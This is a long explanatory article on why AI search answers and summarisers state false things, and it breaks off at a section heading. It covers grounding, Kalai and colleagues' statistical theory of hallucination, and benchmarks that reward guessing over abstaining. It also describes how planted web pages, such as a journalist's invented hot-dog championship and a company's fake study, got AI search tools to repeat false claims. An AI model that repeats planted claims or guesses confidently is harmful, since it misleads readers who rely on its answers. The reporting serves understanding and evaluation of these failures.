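# Hallucinations in AI search and summary tools, and what happens when the errors reach serious decisions

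## What an AI hallucination is and where people meet one

An AI hallucination is output from a language model that a product presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it is supposed to report. Language models are the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. In one small example, a user asked Google what year Bob Marley's home in Kingston, Jamaica, became a museum, and the AI Overview gave 1987. The Bob Marley Museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day.

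The answer linked to three sources. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, a 2026 reprint of a New York Times article, they were a Facebook page by Marley's daughter Cedella that gave no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. Getting a museum's opening date wrong by a year harms nobody, but nothing on the screen distinguished this answer from a correct one, and the links made it look better supported than it was.

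### How the text gets written

Given some text, a language model calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Developers train the model by running it over a very large body of writing and adjusting it until its predictions come close to what people wrote.

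The unfinished sentence "The Bob Marley Museum opened in" needs a year, and 1986 and 1987 both fit the grammar and the subject. A model produces the wrong year through the same calculation as the right one, and in the same tone. The ways developers train and test models help explain why they so often fill in a year instead of leaving the question open. Most products also pick among the likely tokens with some randomness, which is one reason the same question can bring different answers. The Star notes that identical Google searches, seconds apart, may produce one accurate Overview and one inaccurate one.

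With retrieval, the system first fetches documents relevant to the question, usually through a search engine, and puts their text next to the question. The model then writes its answer from that material, still one token at a time. AI Overviews work this way. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes a custom version of Google's Gemini model that works with the company's search ranking and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. The answer includes links to web pages as its evidence.

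Consulting a search engine first helps because the model can draw on pages newer than its training or on facts too obscure for it to have learned reliably, and the reader gets sources to check. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time, and the company told the New York Times that Overviews, which search first, do better than that. Xu and colleagues quote a stronger claim from Google, that Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might" (an LLM is a large language model). How far that claim holds depends partly on which errors one counts.

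### Two kinds of error, four kinds of answer

A system that cites sources can make two kinds of error. A factual error is a false statement. A faithfulness error is a statement that does not match the text the system received or cited. A statement can contain either kind of error, both, or neither. A claim is grounded if the cited source supports it.

| | Grounded: the cited source supports the claim | Ungrounded: the cited source does not support the claim |
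|---|---|---|
| **True** | "The museum opened in 1986", with a link to the *Gleaner*'s report of the opening | "The museum opened in 1986", with a link to Cedella Marley's Facebook page, which gives no date |
| **False** | A BBC podcast host leads the field of hot-dog-eating technology journalists, with his win at a championship that he had invented on his blog as the evidence | The Classical Music Hall of Fame has no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction, with a link to the organisation's website, which lists him |

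The two true answers are constructed for illustration. Google displayed both of the false ones, and they call for different repairs.

Thomas Germain, the podcast host, published a blog post about a fictitious South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship and ranked himself first. A day later, Google named him first among half a dozen technology journalists skilled at competitive eating. The answer accurately repeated a false page, so a better choice of sources would have prevented the error. It would not have prevented the error about Ma, the cellist, because the search step had already found the right website. The site listed him among 165 inductees, but the answer contradicted the list.

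A true but ungrounded answer does no harm to a reader who simply believes it, but it is a problem for one who wants to check it. Manos Koukoumidis, who heads Oumi, the startup that tested AI Overviews for the New York Times, complains that such an answer gives the reader no way to know that it is true. In Oumi's test of February 2026, 56% of the correct answers linked to pages that did not completely support them. This is a strict standard, since an answer with one unsupported detail among several supported ones would fail it.

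Later figures measure different cells of the table. Some tests compare answers with an answer key, as Oumi's accuracy score does. These count the bottom row, whether or not the links support the answers. Others compare claims with the cited pages, as Xu and colleagues did when they found that the pages failed to support 11.0% of claims. These count the right-hand column, whether or not the claims are true. Two careful studies of one product can therefore report quite different error rates and both be correct. Adding the rates together would count some errors twice.

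The table's cells are less distinct than they appear. "Ungrounded" covers both claims that the cited page contradicts and claims that it does not address, which Xu and colleagues count separately. The Marley answer is clearly false, but it is hard to place in either column because one of its three cited pages contained both 1986 and 1987. It would pass if a checker required only one cited page to contain 1987, but fail if the checker required the sources taken together to support that year.

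Under the definition above, three of the four cells count as hallucination. Some people use the word only for material that a model makes up without a source. By that narrower definition, Germain's hot-dog title is not a hallucination, and Google's claim about its Overviews is easier to defend. The narrower definition suits an engineer who wants to know which part of the system failed. The distinction matters little to readers, because a false statement misleads them equally whether it originated in the model or on a web page.

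The word "hallucination" also has critics. In medicine it means perceiving something that is not there, and a language model perceives nothing. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the neurologists' term for when a patient with a damaged memory fills the gap with an invented account and sincerely believes it. The comparison captures the fluency and the lack of intent to deceive. But it also likens the model to a human mind, and it fits the Yo-Yo Ma error badly because the correct list was available, so there was no gap to fill. "Hallucination" remains the common word.

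### Three kinds of product

Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story in late 2025 about a possible lawsuit over the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. He had not known that Hogan was dead, so he asked Google when Hogan had died. The AI Overview read, "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased", directly above a *Daily Mail* headline about the death.

Punwasi used a search engine and got an AI-written answer by default. Xu and colleagues point out that many people in his position may not realise that a machine wrote what they are reading. Google does not show an Overview for every search. In the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues found one on 64.7% of trending queries phrased as questions and on 9.5% of the others. So people who type whole questions, who may well be the less practised searchers, see far more of these answers than people who type keywords.

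AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity are products that people choose to open. They hold a conversation, and many of them can search the web, though they don't do so for every question. If an assistant answers without searching and the user has supplied no text, the answer has no source to misreport, so only factual errors are possible, and the reader has no link to follow. Assistants and search are also becoming less distinct. Google announced in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that it had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational form of search, into one experience.

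Summary tools start from existing material. A phone condenses notifications into a line, an office program shortens a long document, and other software turns a recorded meeting or medical consultation into notes. These tools usually don't need to search, so the quality of web pages has little effect on their accuracy. Their typical failure is a faithfulness error, in which the summary misrepresents an accurate original. Readers have difficulty noticing these errors because most of them wanted a summary to avoid reading the original.

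### How many people meet them

Search answers have the widest reach. Google said at its developer conference in May 2026, and again in *I/O 2026* (2026), that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. This is the company's own count of how many people the product reaches, and it does not measure how many read the answers or relied on them. Survey evidence also suggests wide reach. Researchers surveyed people in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Simon (2026), a co-author of the report, writes in a summary, *AI is becoming an information gateway*, that 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries in search in the previous week.

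Deliberate use is nearly as common. In the six countries where the researchers have earlier data, 51% of people now use a standalone AI system such as ChatGPT every week. The most common purpose is getting information, which 38% had used generative AI for in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Much of this replaces ordinary web searches, with 24% researching a topic and 18% looking for answers to factual questions, while 20% wanted advice. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports a statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that the company's Gemini app alone has reached one billion users.

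News is a smaller use, and estimates of it differ. Simon gives 9% for the six countries, three times the share in 2024. *News Report 2026* (2026), published in September by the British communications regulator Ofcom, puts the share of UK adults who use AI tools for news at 21%. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, adds that Ofcom interviewed 5,397 adults, that the share was 37% among people aged 25 to 34, and that Ofcom had never asked the question before, so there is no earlier British figure for comparison. Differences in the survey questions probably explain much of the gap. Ofcom asked about a whole month, while the Reuters Institute asked mostly about the past week, and Ofcom words its survey to include news that people merely came across.

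Use of summary tools is the hardest to measure. In the nine-country survey, 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news in the past week. In a separate Reuters Institute survey of 45 markets, 34% of people who use chatbots for news ask them for summaries, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026). Both figures cover only news, so they leave out notification digests and meeting notes, which many people receive without choosing to because a phone maker or an employer switched the feature on.

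Simon reports that 75% of people who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers. A main reason for using AI, named by 64%, was getting a faster and easier answer, while only 21% said that the information was more reliable than they could find elsewhere.

### From a museum date to a serious decision

A high-stakes decision is one in which a single wrong fact can do hard-to-reverse harm to someone's health, liberty, finances or rights. Examples include a doctor's choice of dose, a judge's ruling and an officer's decision to arrest. Human supervision means that a named person checks the AI output before it takes effect and has the power to reject it. The small print under each AI Overview, "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses", falls well short of that because it names nobody to check the answer, which is already on the screen.

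People use the same chatbots for everyday questions, such as one about a museum, and for serious ones, such as one about chest pain. In Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, which also covers adults, 64% of adults in Great Britain had used a chatbot in the previous six months, and a quarter of those users had looked up medical advice.

We need an argument to get from errors in everyday products to conclusions about where a person must check, because most of the measurements come from trivia questions, trending searches and news. A hospital or a court may use a different tool, on different text, with a trained professional as the reader. That professional might catch an error as Punwasi did, when he noticed a headline that contradicted the answer above it. But they might also be short of time and have no headline to compare with the answer.

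## Why language models state false things with confidence

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into one that answers questions, and one aim is to stop it from stating confident falsehoods. According to the best-developed explanation of hallucination, the errors originate in pretraining and persist because of the tests that developers use to compare finished models.

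*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) worked out the first half of this explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalised it and added the second half. For the 2025 paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would realise that the model was guessing, but a user normally sees only one.

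### Writing a true statement and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with deciding whether a given statement is valid, a task they call the Is-It-Valid problem. Writing is harder, because a model that writes only valid statements has in effect already sorted them from the invalid ones. Whatever makes the sorting difficult will therefore also cause errors in the writing.

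To put a number on this, take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid ones and errors. Build a test in which half the items come from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. Look up the probability with which the model would write each statement, and accept the statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

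err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false;
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model, used in this way, classifies wrongly;
- |V| is the number of valid statements, usually far smaller than |E|;
- δ is a measure of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of the training text that they make up.

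The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classification can fail. It can accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but passes only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so every such failure adds at least twice its weight in the test to the model's error rate. The classification can also reject a valid statement because the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements, as a group, about as much probability as the training text does. Few of them are valid, and each valid one has only a tiny probability, so most of the group's probability must go to false statements.

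Suppose a model must give someone's birthday from 365 possible dates, has no information about it and cannot decline to answer. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as wrong, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2, and δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

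The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect that after pretraining. If the model gave the accepted statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so a training process that rewards good prediction should already have done so. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this argument. The base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but matched less closely after reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards preferred answers.

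Calibrated language models still produce false statements. A base model that gives every date a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated about a birthday that was not in its training data. But any date it writes will probably be wrong, and a reader who sees "15 June" can't tell that the model gave it a probability of only 1/365. Kalai and Vempala point out that the model is unlikely to continue with "actually never mind, I have no idea" unless its training text contains such retractions.

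### Birthdays that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday is mentioned nowhere else in it, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The link between facts that appear only once and errors relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are one-offs, about a fifth of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays are missing from that text. The model can only guess those dates, and it will almost always guess wrong. It need not get the one-off birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen, even once,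 and chooses at random for the rest, and its error rate is also close to 20%.

The full statement of the result is

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. Here sr is the share of one-off facts, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million birthday statements and perfect calibration, 20% shrinks to a guaranteed 18%. With one million it shrinks to about 8%. The round figure is therefore what the bound approaches when there is a lot of data.

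It also rests on several assumptions:

- The facts are arbitrary, so that no pattern in other people's birthdays helps with this one.
- Each question has one correct answer and one way to write it.
- The training text contains no false birthdays.
- Questions about a person come up as often as the training text mentions that person's birthday.
- The model is a calibrated base model, before any post-training.

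Dropping the assumption of clean data would, if anything, raise the expected error rate. But developers can deliberately train a model so that the calibration assumption no longer holds, and much of the dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable is about this possibility.

Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the result considered what a model writes unprompted, rather than its answers to questions. Their example was a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. If half of such sentences appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should make up about half of the ones it writes. Most published articles, however, appear repeatedly, in indexes and on their authors' web pages, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason that a model must invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible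 cause, since a model has to store many other things.

*Innovation* (2026), a follow-up paper, explains that the earlier framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes. If a model's training text came from Wikipedia, anything it wrote that was absent from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, even if it were true.

Some errors do not come from gaps in the training data. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word and correctly counts one D. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. Better models and cleaner data can reduce both kinds of error, but they cannot supply a fact that nobody recorded, such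 as someone's birthday.

### Why guessing pays in tests

Post-training removes some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks for much of what remains. A benchmark is a standard set of questions that developers use to compare models, and they use the scores to choose data, methods and the version to release. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark each answer either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

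Under that rule, a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.3 points for answering and 0 for declining. Even a blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. Students have the same reason to fill in every blank on an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers.

Accuracy scores can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers, as results on SimpleQA show. OpenAI built this benchmark from 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have a single answer, and Oumi later used it to test AI Overviews. OpenAI checked the answer key by having a third person answer a sample of the questions, and it estimates in *Introducing SimpleQA* that about 3% of the questions are faulty. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an OpenAI post that accompanied the paper, compares two of the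 company's small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the question. For a chosen threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can then expect

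p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t reduces this to p − t, so answering beats declining only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and the model with 30% confidence can expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8. It should decline.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 30% confidence | At 80% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
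| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2. Its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues added an experiment to the version of their work published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard that had the model answer twice and withheld the answer if the model judged that the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline score would leave it out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, models with the safeguard scored higher at every penalty from 0 to 9.

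The same experiment showed that the models were overconfident. They declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by refusing every question.

The evidence for the incentive account is weaker than the evidence for the mathematics. The experiment shows which design would rank higher on a scoreboard, but it did not involve training the same model under two grading rules to see whether the errors went away. And gpt-5-thinking-mini declined half the questions on SimpleQA while accuracy still dominated the scoreboards, so developers can evidently train models to abstain without waiting for the benchmarks to change. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which decides which scores to pursue. Still, the incentive to guess is real, as the account requires.

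### A familiar name switches off the refusal

Interpretability researchers record a model's internal activity as it processes a question and look for patterns, called features, that correspond to something recognisable. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the best-known result, from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, declines to answer by default. When a question contains a name the model recognises, "known entity" features become active and suppress the refusal.

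Anthropic's researchers suspect that many hallucinations occur when this mechanism misfires and the features suppress the refusal even though the model has no reliable answer. That would also explain the confident tone, because once the refusal is suppressed, the model writes its answer as it would any other.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something similar in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from a different company, Google. They used sparse autoencoders, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into simpler components, and found components that track whether the model can recall facts about a person or thing. They also altered these components to test whether doing so changed the model's behavior, which provides stronger evidence than a correlation.

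But even when a model recognises a name, it may have the wrong fact about it. The forum post repeated the work on Gemma in other languages and found that the model, prompted in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. The recognition mechanism worked as usual, but the model had the wrong location. These errors are probably most common with obscure facts about famous names, like the opening date of Bob Marley's museum. Both models in these studies are small and date from 2024, so the details may differ in current ones.

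### Recent scores, with the refusals counted

The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong guesses (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering, and test what a model can recall and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with nothing lost for declining to answer. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1 in the table above.

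When the AA-Omniscience benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54. The top score rose even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it than on the old one.

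Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, has the highest accuracy at 68%, but its net score is 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined, or answered only in part, about 10%. The same calculation works for Gemini 4 Carbon, so the two models can be compared under other penalties.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
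| Declined or partly answered | about 10% | about 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | about 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −130 | about 18 |

(The Gemini percentages add up to 101 because of rounding.)

Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice when a wrong answer loses less than about half a point, as in a quiz, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better when it loses more. At a penalty of 9 points, leaving every question unanswered would score higher than relying on Claude Fable 5.1. The last two rows are hypothetical because neither model was told about such penalties, and both might have declined to answer more often if they had been.

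Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, not how often it is wrong overall. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The figures above imply a rate of about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, although only 22% of its responses were wrong. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest rate, at 4%. The lowest rate in the April 2026 results, which used the older questions, was 17%.

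A low rate alone does not make a model useful. Gemini 4 Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it got at most about half of the questions right. None of these figures gives the error rate for everyday use, because the questions are deliberately hard and the benchmark measures recall, while many products can search before they answer.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, rejecting a claim they find in several works, including *Hallucination is Inevitable*, a 2024 paper by Ziwei Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli. As a counterexample, they describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It could answer what these cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate. OpenAI also says that models can abstain when they are uncertain.

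Kalai and Vempala prove that a base model must make errors if it is calibrated and its subject is full of arbitrary facts that its training text does not cover. They warn against reading this as proof that hallucination is inevitable, although their paper's title, "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", suggests it. A model that avoids those errors on such a subject cannot be calibrated in their sense, but developers are free to accept that, and post-training already moves models away from calibration.

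The counterexample also proves less than it seems to. It shows that a system without hallucinations can exist, but that system answers only a fixed list of questions, and people use chatbots because they respond to almost anything. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite theoretical work by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

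Abstention also depends on how well the model can tell when it is unsure. By declining 52% of the SimpleQA questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini avoided many errors, but it was still wrong on 26 of every 48 questions it answered. OpenAI argues that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer. It gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can decline any question in that language. A model that has learned some Māori must judge how far to trust what it has learned, which is harder. A rule to decline when unsure will not catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

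Mathematically, language models could hallucinate far less than current ones do if they declined to answer more questions, and scores from the past year suggest that developers have begun to accept that tradeoff. The mathematics gives no reason to expect an assistant that answers every question and is never wrong.

Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for faithfulness errors, in which a model misreports a text it has been given. A system that could check each answer against the source could reject those that the source doesn't support. Google's answer about Yo-Yo Ma, which contradicted the list it linked to, was an avoidable error of this kind.

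## How a search answer is assembled and where each step fails

A search answer can go wrong before the model starts writing. For a question such as "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's guide for website owners, Google's software has to decide whether to show an AI Overview, turn the question into several searches, fetch pages and choose among them, write the text and attach links. Google has outlined these steps but keeps most of its criteria private, so outsiders have to infer much from the finished answers.

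### Deciding whether to answer

According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an Overview appears when the company's systems predict that it will add something to the ordinary results and have high confidence in its quality. Google tries to withhold Overviews on highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. Google does not publish the list of topics or the confidence level it requires. The lawn question would probably get an Overview, since Xu and colleagues found them on 84% of trending queries that began with "how".

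Their observations fit Google's description only in part. Overviews appeared on 13.7% of all the trending queries they tried and on 7.5% of those about politics, but on 26.6% of those about health. On 2 April 2026, when NASA launched its Artemis II Moon mission, the share rose to 32.1%, although Google gives current events as a reason for limiting Overviews. Science queries trigger Overviews more often on any day, which may explain some of the rise.

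When a question has a false premise, the system should stop at this step or at least reject the premise in its answer. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, reported that when someone asked Google in May 2024 about the health benefits of running with scissors, the Overview recommended it as cardio exercise that would "improve your pores and give you strength". A search for the benefits of something tends to fetch pages about benefits, so once the system has accepted such a question, the later steps are unlikely to correct the premise.

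### One question becomes several

A model next writes a set of related queries, and the software runs them all at once. Google calls this query fan-out. For the lawn question, Google's guide suggests "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". The user did not mention herbicides, so the scope of the answer now depends partly on queries the model wrote. Google's *AI features and your website* says only that Overviews "may" use the technique, not how often they do.

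Google lists misread queries among the causes of bad Overviews. It also warns that AI Mode, its conversational search, can give different answers to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" In a conversation, earlier questions also affect how the system rewrites a query. After a comparison of cats and dogs, it should read "Which one lives longer?" as a question about those animals, but it sometimes carries over context the user meant to leave behind.

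Clear public cases of failure at this step are hard to find. An Overview does not list the searches behind it, so someone who spots a wrong answer usually can't tell whether the rewritten query or a later step caused it.

### Jokes, planted pages and old pages

Google's ranking systems then fetch pages from its index. Plenty of good pages cover weedy lawns, but some questions have almost none, which search engineers call a data void. The system may then build its answer from whatever pages exist.

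AI Overviews made errors in public within weeks of May 2024, when Google released them to everyone in the United States. Google answered the query "How many rocks should I eat?" by saying that the right rocks could be good for you because of their minerals. In another Overview, it suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to stop the cheese from sliding off.

Google explained in *AI Overviews*, a post from the end of that month, that practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread. One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article, apparently from *The Onion*, that a geological software company had republished on its website. The advice about glue came from a discussion forum. In both cases the model repeated what it had found, so these factual errors had a source. Google added that many other circulating screenshots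 were fake, including some about smoking during pregnancy.

The company made more than a dozen changes, including improving its detection of nonsensical queries, limiting its use of satire and of forum posts that could mislead, and no longer showing Overviews for some kinds of query where they had not helped. But a few weeks later The Verge got the glue advice again by asking how much glue to add to pizza. Roytburg reports that the Overview cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Her colleagues at *Fortune* then tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue and got no Overview.

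Thomas Germain deliberately exploited a data void with a web page about a made-up 2026 hot-dog championship. He wrote the page in about 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice*, and both Google and ChatGPT repeated his claim. There was almost no search interest in hot-dog-eating technology journalists, as Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out, so his page had no competition.

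Germain also published a list of invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. During an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host searched for the subject and got an Overview describing Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who supposedly directed traffic with hoops. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published an article that gave herself the hot-dog title, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. He suspects that more pages repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. If he is right, the hot-dog title and the glue advice persisted for a similar reason. An article that debunks a claim has to repeat it, and a search system can then retrieve the article as further support for the claim.

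Companies have better reasons than Germain to try this. He told Scientific American he had found that AI answers about a medical product relied on a fake study the company had put online. Companies do a milder version of this when they publish commercial lists that rank themselves first.

A page can also mislead because it is old. Before the 2026 Oscars, an Overview estimated that the ceremony would end around 10:30 p.m., but the cited page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. Xu and colleagues did not count this as an unsupported claim, because another source gave the usual length of the show, and the estimate may well have been reasonable. But a reader would have taken it for the 2026 schedule.

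When sources disagree, the system has to choose between them or report the disagreement. One Overview listed *Good Grief* as Dan Levy's 2024 debut as a feature director. Netflix's page listed 2024, but *The Hollywood Reporter*, which the Overview also cited, listed 2023. A search for one person or firm can also fetch pages about another with a similar name, and a summary written from both may attribute the acts of one to the other. An AI answer confused publishers in Munich with other firms. The publishers had no way to correct the mistake at its source, since each page may have been accurate about the firm it described.

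### Pages that other models wrote

Some of the pages a search system retrieves are written by language models. To find out how many, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, took 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment from collections of real users' queries and submitted them through the ordinary web interfaces of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different sources. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, which they checked with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text.

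Pangram classified about 16% of the sources as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Nearly all of these pages came from outside the 25 most-cited websites, so blocking a few large sites would remove few of them.

The true share is probably higher. Pangram correctly classified all 200 human-written texts in a preliminary test, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-written material. The 31% figure assumes that a model wrote all 105. Allaham and Diakopoulos also left out pages that Pangram marked only as possibly AI-written.

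AI-written pages are not necessarily wrong, and the audit did not check whether these were. Google allows such pages in its results if they meet its quality standards. But if someone publishes a false claim generated by one model, another model can use it as a source. The second model may then repeat the claim accurately, with a working link, and a reader who follows the link will find what looks like confirmation.

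### Writing from the pages

Retrieved text reduces factual errors by changing the probabilities the model calculates. If a page gives 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, the model becomes much more likely to write "1986". Google's claim that Overviews are wrong less often than Gemini 3 without search is therefore plausible.

But the same network still calculates the probabilities, and its training still affects them. It doesn't keep what the page says separate from what it learned in training, so it may make a faithfulness error by completing a sentence with a detail that usually goes with the subject but isn't on the page.

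A Google AI Overview stated that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but according to one of the pages it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering lunar orbit. Earlier crewed missions did enter orbit, and a model trained on many articles about them could easily repeat that detail for Artemis II. Nobody outside Google can confirm that this was the cause, and the model might instead have misread "loop around".

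Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, offer broader evidence of this blending. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,109 questions and asked for claims supported by YouTube videos. Three other models compared 11,943 of the resulting claims with the transcript, title, description and date of the cited video. The most lenient model judged 3.7% of the claims unsupported, and the strictest 18.7%. Gemini more often added a specific detail that was missing from the video's text, or exaggerated what the video said, than contradicted it outright.

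Claims that shared fewer words with the video's transcript were more likely to be unsupported. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello take this as a sign that Gemini was adding details from its training and citing the video for them. The evidence is indirect. The judges never saw the pictures, so they would count a figure that appeared only on screen as unsupported. A claim with an added detail will also share fewer words with the transcript wherever the detail came from. Still, an exact percentage makes a claim sound better researched, and few people will watch a whole video to check it.

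### Attaching the links

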